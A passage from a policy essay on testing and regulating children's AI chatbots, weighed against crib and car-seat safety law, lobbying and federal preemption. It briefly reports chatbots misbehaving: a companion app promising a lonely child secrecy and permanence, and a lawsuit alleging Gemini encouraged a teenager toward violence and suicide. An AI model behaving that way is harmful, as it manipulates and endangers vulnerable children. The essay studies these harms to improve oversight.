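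A similar problem affects the Institute's test of age prediction. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI says its prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon to judge whether the feature works. A parent might still reasonably consider two weeks too long. A legal test would have to settle details such as its length in advance, just as the crash test specifies how to install the seat.

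Emotional dependence takes longer to develop than any of these tests lasted. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes an app that promised a lonely 10-year-old, played by an AI, that it would never leave and would keep her secret. A tester can count such promises, but the simulated child can't become lonelier or stop seeing her friends. KORA also acknowledges that its short conversations miss bonds that form over weeks. Another group, apgard, planned to release a benchmark at the end of 2026 that follows warning signs over time, but it too would measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than its effect on a child.

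### A company that updates its model every month

Suppose a company offers teenagers a chatbot for homework and companionship and replaces its model every month. The product has four main parts. The base model is the trained system that generates the text. The system prompt contains standing instructions the company gives the model, such as "the user is 13". The memory feature stores information from earlier conversations, and the app provides the screens, age settings and alerts.

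Under the rule for children's products, the company would have to test again after any change that it knew, or should have known, could affect compliance. Applied to the chatbot, the rule might work like this:

| Part that changes | Closest change to a crib | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Moving production to another factory | Everything |
| System prompt | No good equivalent | All the conversation tests |
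| Memory | A new bolt, which can weaken the whole crib | Long conversations, on accounts with weeks of history |
| App | New paint, if the change is isolated | The feature that changed |

The rule is easiest to apply to the base model, because the company knows when it installs a new one and KORA's results show that safety can fall when the model changes. But testing can take longer than the time between updates. The Institute's second round of tests on ChatGPT lasted from 25 August to 28 September, so a company with monthly updates would have replaced the model before the testers finished. Automated tests are much faster, and KORA says that a developer can set up its benchmark in less than an hour. The company could run automated tests before each monthly release and pay for a slower expert assessment once or twice a year.

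The size of a change to the system prompt is a poor guide to its importance. In Arif's tests, adding one sentence about the child's age raised scores by an average of 1.7 points out of five, so deleting that sentence could presumably lower them by as much. The company would need to test almost any edit to instructions about safety or users' ages. Some developers already do this. Pebble, which uses the KORA benchmark, switched model suppliers because of the results, then adjusted its system prompt and ran the benchmark again.

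Memory is the most serious obstacle to testing chatbots the way other products are tested. New cribs from the same batch are nearly identical, but copies of a chatbot start to differ as soon as children use them. A chatbot tested on a new account in a laboratory may behave differently from one that a lonely teenager has confided in for three months. A tester could create histories for a range of fictional teenagers and test those accounts, but they would cover only a tiny fraction of the histories that real users create.

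Changes to the app are often easier to test, since an engineer can check whether an age setting or a time limit works. In the Institute's tests, teenagers could get around a parent's Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device. But a change that looks minor may still affect a conversation. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked one tester to rate it in the app store. The company might not have considered adding that request a safety change.

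Component testing would save the company less work than it saves a crib maker. Unlike the lead content of paint, a model's behaviour changes with what the company adds, including the system prompt, memory and filters, so a supplier's test of the base model reveals less about the finished product. It could still be a useful first check, especially if the supplier had to tell its customers before changing the model. KORA tested 11 apps through their real interfaces and also checked 22 features, such as the sign-up process and privacy policy. It graded 47% of the conversations as failures and found that the apps' settings generally looked safer than their conversations.

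Even KORA ran only four conversations per risk in each app. An app that failed one conversation in ten on a given risk would still pass all four about two times in three. Running more conversations would cost little, so a test required by law could easily use hundreds.

Periodic testing would still be worthwhile even if the company stopped updating its model, because a chatbot's information goes out of date, much as a crib maker's mould wears down. KORA found that Meta AI had given a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been disconnected since 2023. But the longest testing intervals for children's products, one to three years, are based on the design staying the same between tests, so they are far too long for a chatbot that changes every month.

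Companies also try out several versions on different users at the same time. For example, during a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT showed a tester two answers and asked which was better. To find out which version harmed a child, an investigator would need a record of the model and system prompt behind each reply. A chatbot company could store this record with each conversation, much as crib makers put a batch number on every crib.

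### Ratings from the Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media modelled its Institute on crash-test ratings and plans to publish free tests that developers can run themselves. The Institute can move quickly because it needs no new law. It published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens seven weeks after the launch, whereas American regulators took more than two decades to write a side-impact test for car seats.

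The Institute's ratings have five levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Even a rare harm is enough for the worst rating if it is severe. That is a sensible warning to parents, but it makes progress hard to see, since a company could halve its rate of severe failures without improving its rating. The Institute's experts also rate products by judgment instead of a formula, so another team might rate the same product differently. That would be a serious problem if the rating decided whether a company could sell the product.

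The Institute's funding weakens the comparison with insurers' crash tests. Insurers pay for injuries and repairs after crashes, so they benefit if the ratings lead to safer cars. The Institute's industry funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, and AI companies benefit from good ratings whether or not their products are safe. Underwriters Laboratories is a closer comparison, because manufacturers pay it to test their products. The Institute says that funders have no control over its standards or results.

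The Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings so far don't show obvious favouritism. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", and the Institute later gave ChatGPT its worst rating. KORA also ranked Anthropic's models highest, which makes Claude's better rating look less suspicious. Funders could still influence the Institute less directly, for example if it avoided topics that might cost it future donations. Charging every large chatbot company a compulsory fee, without letting it choose its tester, would reduce that risk.

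The Institute's larger weakness is that companies can ignore it. It asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, and OpenAI disputed the findings. Parents read crash-test ratings before buying a car, but a teenager can open a free chatbot without asking anyone. Underwriters Laboratories gained influence partly because shops wanted its mark on electrical goods. App stores could give the Institute similar influence by requiring a minimum score for apps aimed at children. The Institute would also need access to products before release, which it has asked companies to provide. Without that access, children will continue to use products before the Institute has tested them.

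### Approval and recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for Brookings, Bernstein (2026) proposes much stricter rules. Before launching a companion chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. The FDA, the FTC or a new agency could recall chatbots already in use. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their chatbots, such as how many hours they spend on them.

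Bernstein argues that competition discourages safety, because a company that makes its companion less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. Her approach would also put the burden of proof on the company. The congressional staff who investigated the Rock 'n Play wanted the same for new infant products.

The recall part of Bernstein's plan is more practical, because chatbot companies can change their products remotely, as carmakers already do to fix some defects. She expects that an agency would seldom have to order a recall, since the threat of one encourages companies to act voluntarily. To deal with companies based abroad, she suggests making app stores remove illegal companions and restricting payments to them. Those measures would reach most ordinary apps, but they would do less about free websites and would not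 reach models that people had already downloaded.

Approval before sale is harder to defend with the tests now available. A company could produce evidence about its safeguards, but showing that a chatbot doesn't displace friendships would probably require a trial that followed children for months. Bernstein cites Phang and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) as evidence that heavy use increases loneliness. That research included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 adults, but the participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Loneliness may have led some of them to use it more, so even this large trial did not establish whether heavy use increases loneliness.

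Monthly updates make the problem worse, because a company might replace its model several times before a trial ends. The FDA partly solves this for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This approach would suit updates to a chatbot's crisis resources, but it would be riskier for a new base model, whose effects on long conversations are hard to predict.

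Requiring approval could also keep out products that help some people. Bernstein's notes mention a study in which 3% of student users said that the companion app Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. These self-reports can't show that the app saved lives, but an agency would have to weigh such evidence against the harms. Bernstein points out that most drug companies that answer the FDA's objections and reapply eventually win approval. Her case for copying FDA review depends partly on how well that review works, but she doesn't address the debate about it.

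Her description of proposed bans as "recalls" is less convincing. A recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is dangerous, and the company can sell it again once it has fixed the defect. The GUARD Act would instead ban all AI companions for minors. A company could offer its chatbot to minors again by removing the features that make it a companion, but not by proving that those features were safe.

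## Why AI products have faced weaker rules before sale

In the United States, a manufacturer needs laboratory test results before it can sell a crib, but a company can release a chatbot that millions of teenagers will use without showing anyone that it is safe for them. People usually explain the difference in one of five ways: AI is new, its harms are hard to prove, chatbots have too many uses for one standard, software has always had light rules, or AI companies have blocked stricter rules. These explanations lead to different predictions about which products get rules and when, so the history of cribs and car seats can help test them.

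### Is AI simply new?

If newness explains the gap, other new products should also have gone years without a good rule. The table shows the number of years from wide sale to the first binding American rule, and from that rule to one that addressed the product's main known danger. Each rule is dated by when it took effect.

| Product | Wide sale | First rule | Wait | Rule on the main danger | Further wait |
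|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seats | 1968 | 1971 | 3 years | 1981 | 10 years |
| Drop-side cribs | Before 1950 | 1974 | Over 20 years | 2011 | 37 years |
| Inclined sleepers | 2009 | 2022 | 13 years | 2022 | None |
| Chatbots | 2022 | 2025, in one state | 3 years | None yet | 1 year so far |

The 1968 starting date for car seats is generous, because parents had already been buying the old platforms for decades. The choice of main danger is also a matter of judgment. The 1981 standard dealt with frontal crashes, but NHTSA did not issue a side-impact test until 2022.

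New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed two months later. Chatbots had their first rule about as soon as car seats did, and ten years sooner than inclined sleepers. If a good rule takes as long to follow the first one as the car seat crash test did, it will arrive in about 2035, or in 2062 on the crib timetable. Adam's Law may shorten the wait, since its risk assessments start in 2027 and its audits in 2029, though neither includes a set test.

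Counting in years makes AI regulation look faster than it is, because chatbots spread so quickly. Brookings notes that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months, whereas Fisher-Price took nearly ten years to sell 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers. If each sleeper held two babies for six months apiece, that comes to about 4.7 million child-years of use. Roughly 10 million American teenagers use a chatbot every week, so they pass that total in about six months. An hour with a chatbot isn't equivalent to a night in a sleeper, but a fault in a popular chatbot can reach far more children before regulators begin to act.

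Newness also can't fully explain the weaker rules, because some new products face strict rules from the first day. A new drug needs FDA approval, and since 2022 a new kind of infant bed has had to meet the bassinet standard. A new product avoids strict rules only where the law imposes none until someone writes a standard for that type of product.

### Harm that is hard to prove

The lawsuits show that harm from a chatbot is much harder to prove than harm from a broken crib. If this difference determines how quickly products are regulated, we should expect rules sooner for products that break than for products whose harm is arguable.

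Recalls have tended to come sooner when a product visibly broke. Anyone could see what a folded rail had done in Kolcraft's Travel-Lite crib, and the company recalled it after three deaths, a little over three years after it went on sale. Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play sleeper didn't break, so the company could blame loose bedding or a baby who had rolled over, and the recall took more than nine years.

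A clear cause of harm has not always led to faster rules. According to the Consumer Federation of America, five manufacturers sold 1.5 million portable cribs with collapsing top rails like the Travel-Lite's, and the official count of deaths reached 19. The cause was clear throughout, yet Congress took ten years after Danny Keysar's death to pass the section of law named after him, and the federal play yard standard came only in 2012, fourteen years after he died. California acted much faster on a disputed harm, with Governor Newsom signing Adam's Law thirteen months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

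In both cases bereaved parents did much to persuade legislators. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a letter that families sent to the leaders of two Senate committees shortly before the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act. Legislators seem to respond more to a known child with determined parents than to agreement about the cause. But a death does not guarantee a law, since four children had died in Travel-Lites before Danny and no legislature had acted.

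Disputed harm more clearly affects what the law requires. CPSC knew that loose screws had contributed to deaths, so it could stop laboratories from tightening them during a test. Legislators who read about a teenager's suicide can require a crisis protocol, but they have no agreed measure of a dangerous conversation to write into a bill. Judges may have to work out the details first. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that rulings in the growing number of chatbot lawsuits could set standards in practice. In one of those lawsuits, a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass killing and later to take his own life.

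### Too many uses for one standard

A crib has one use and one kind of user, so a laboratory can test it by imitating a toddler shaking the rails. ChatGPT is harder to test because programmers, lawyers and 9-year-olds use it for different things. If this explains the weaker rules, AI products with a narrow purpose should face stricter rules than general ones, and in California some do. The state has banned toys with companion chatbots until 2031, but lets companies offer companion chatbots on phones if they take precautions. It exempts customer service bots from those precautions.

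The explanation doesn't hold for the years before the ban. The intended user of a talking bear for four-year-olds is as obvious as that of a crib, yet nobody had to check what the bear would say before it went on sale.

Regulators have also written standards for products that many kinds of people use, addressing one hazard at a time. Cars carry commuters, children and furniture, and NHTSA can still require them to protect people in a crash. A law could similarly require tests of how a chatbot answers a 13-year-old in crisis without regulating the computer code and legal memos it writes.

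A child safety law is more expensive and less popular when the product has many users. The crib standard imposes nothing on people without small children, but a chatbot company has to find out which of its users are young, and age checks can inconvenience every adult user. Having many users also gives companies more to argue about when legislators decide which chatbots to cover.

### Rules inherited from the internet

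Lawmakers may also have treated chatbots as the latest kind of software and applied existing software rules to them. According to Brookings, American governments have been strict about medicines but have either left information technology alone or waited to see what would happen. Social media spread among children under this approach, and legislators were still arguing about what to do about social media when chatbots arrived.

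Ambrose complains that legislators have borrowed content restrictions and bans, as well as age checks, from social media laws. She thinks the borrowed rules are the wrong ones, and Brookings thinks they are too light, but both trace chatbot policy to internet policy. The bills support this account, since most are about age checks, disclosures and parental controls, and very few require the laboratory test or certificate used in product law.

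AI regulation has inherited legal limits as well as habits from internet regulation. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that First Amendment challenges have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. Crib makers have no comparable defence because cribs are not a form of expression.

Fear of foreign rivals reinforces the preference for light rules. AI companies argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to The Next Web (2026). Toy and crib makers also had foreign competitors, but their products weren't considered important to national power. The argument has some weight against rules that would slow work on the most capable models, but much less against testing how a finished chatbot talks to children. Since 2023, China itself has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many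 public chatbots. Those assessments focus on political content, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from building strong models.

Nonnecke answers the argument that safety rules hold back innovation by pointing to two large regulated industries. After decades of safety rules, cars contribute $1.2 trillion a year to the American economy and toys more than $155 billion. Her figures show that an industry can grow large under such rules, but not what the rules cost. Big toy companies coped with the 2008 testing requirements far more easily than people who carved toy trains at home.

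### Federal attempts to override state laws

The preference for light rules is most explicit in the campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. Congress refused twice that year because members of both parties objected, according to the news outlet NOTUS. The first time, in July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

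President Trump then issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. It presents state rules as an obstacle to American leadership in AI and calls for a single federal standard that would replace most state AI laws. The law firm Moore & Van Allen quotes the order's list of exceptions, which begins with "child safety protections".

The White House sent Congress a four-page outline of that standard in March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes the outline's call for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". The exception for children had changed to cover states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", according to IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. That exception would preserve a law against soliciting a child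 for sex, which applies to everyone, but a company could argue that Congress had overridden Adam's Law because it applies only to chatbots.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). One safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law is separate from the state's chatbot law.

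EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each of these moves since December, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, though Congress could override one. Because Congress hasn't done so, the campaign to override state laws can't have directly caused today's weak rules, but it may have made some states more cautious. A three-year override without a federal standard for children would lengthen the period shown in the last row of the table.

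### Testing for security

In 2026 the White House began to arrange tests of AI models before release, out of concern about hacking rather than child safety. Reed recalls that Vice President J.D. Vance had dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing" a year earlier. The administration changed course after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, security agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention children, and it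 rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing.

The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments have similar priorities. Reed counts a dozen national AI safety institutes and says they focus mainly on national security.

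This episode counts against two of the usual explanations, that AI models are too new and have too many uses to be tested before release. The government found a way to test them once it was worried enough about the danger. But it had advantages that nobody has for children's chatbots. An examiner can check whether a model breaks into a computer, and the National Security Agency already employs people who know how. No federal agency is responsible for similar checks on chatbots' conversations with children, and CPSC has been losing staff. Even for hacking, the White House chose a voluntary scheme and ruled out compulsory permission, so the government still preferred light rules after it changed its mind about testing.

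### Lobbying on chatbot bills

If industry pressure explains the weak rules, company lobbyists should have left marks on the laws, and they have. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills introduced in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in early 2026. All six closely resembled a recent Oregon law but differed from it in ways that suited companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could leave out popular products from Meta and Google.
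- The bills limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
- The rules for children applied only when a company had a particular kind of knowledge. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, while Arizona's covered only minors who held an account.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Transformer did not establish who wrote the shared wording, and Google didn't answer its questions. But McQue later reported that Google was helping to write chatbot safety laws.

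Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the bills' knowledge provisions and said Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about how people use their products. Businesses have long argued that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous cases, but Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition warns that some attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce the law themselves.

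Google's own plan for federal law would protect minors by requiring guidelines on how AI interacts with them, notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a protocol for pausing and directing users who ask about self-harm. A company could meet all of these requirements without testing a chatbot before release. According to Tech Policy Press, the plan would limit a new regulator to the most advanced models and their security risks, and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. The White House makes much the same distinction.

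Makers of cribs and car seats also influenced their rules. Some companies' seats passed a crash test years before NHTSA required one. Other companies weakened or delayed the rules. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that set the limit for inclined sleepers at the Rock 'n Play's own angle, and in 2024 several car seat companies asked for more time to meet the side-impact standard. So lobbying alone doesn't explain why cribs need a laboratory test and chatbots don't.

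The two industries have mostly fought over different things. Crib makers argued in technical committees about angles, forces and slats, after everyone had accepted that a crib was a product. Chatbot companies are still arguing about which chatbots the law should cover and who can enforce it. Such lobbying can win a large exemption, but it doesn't always work. In Colorado, industry backed the bill that Transformer described and advocates opposed it, but the state ended up requiring companies to estimate users' ages.

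### Campaign spending

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists among the network's main donors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, calls for stronger safeguards.

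By late June, groups favouring AI safety rules had outspent groups favouring light rules, spending nearly $28 million against $22 million (Fortune, 2026). Much of the money went on one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two sides' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

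Neither side gained much from its spending in November. Stan puts total spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats and reports that most Republicans backed by either camp lost in the closest races. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Voters also learn little about chatbots from the advertisements. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a library of more than 175 advertisements for federal and state candidates, most of which don't discuss AI.

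The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Leading the Future began in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT, so it can't explain why Congress and the states did so little before then. California was one of the states where the networks concentrated their state-level money, yet it passed both Adam's Law and the ban on chatbot toys in 2026. Spending might still have scared legislators elsewhere out of proposing bills. Nobody can count bills that were never proposed, which is the main reason to be careful about dismissing campaign money altogether.

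### Which explanation fits best

A talking bear offers the best comparison because it combines a toy and a chatbot in one product, with the same maker and the same four-year-old user. Toy law required a laboratory to pull at the bear's seams and check its batteries. No law required anyone to test the conversation of the chatbot, which came from the software industry. The law treated the two parts differently because they inherited different rules, not because of the child's age or the number of uses.

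Neither Britain nor the European Union requires an ordinary companion chatbot to pass an outside test before release, although neither has super PACs on the American model and the EU has been much readier than the United States to regulate technology companies. British product safety law still covers only tangible items.

The rules AI products inherited from software therefore explain most of the gap, but newness is a close second, and the example of the bear doesn't fully separate the two causes. Toy experts had no test for conversation partly because toys had only recently begun to converse. The next decade should help distinguish the causes. If the toy standard gains a conversation test by the early 2030s and general chatbots still have none, the inheritance from software will look like the decisive cause. If both have one by then, chatbots will have followed roughly the same path as car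 seats.

The remaining explanations are narrower. Disputes over harm help explain why chatbot laws require protocols and assessments instead of a pass mark. The variety of uses helps explain why AI toys and companion chatbots got rules before general chatbots. Lobbying has affected exemptions and the right to sue, and it could matter much more if Congress reconsiders a national override of state laws in 2027.
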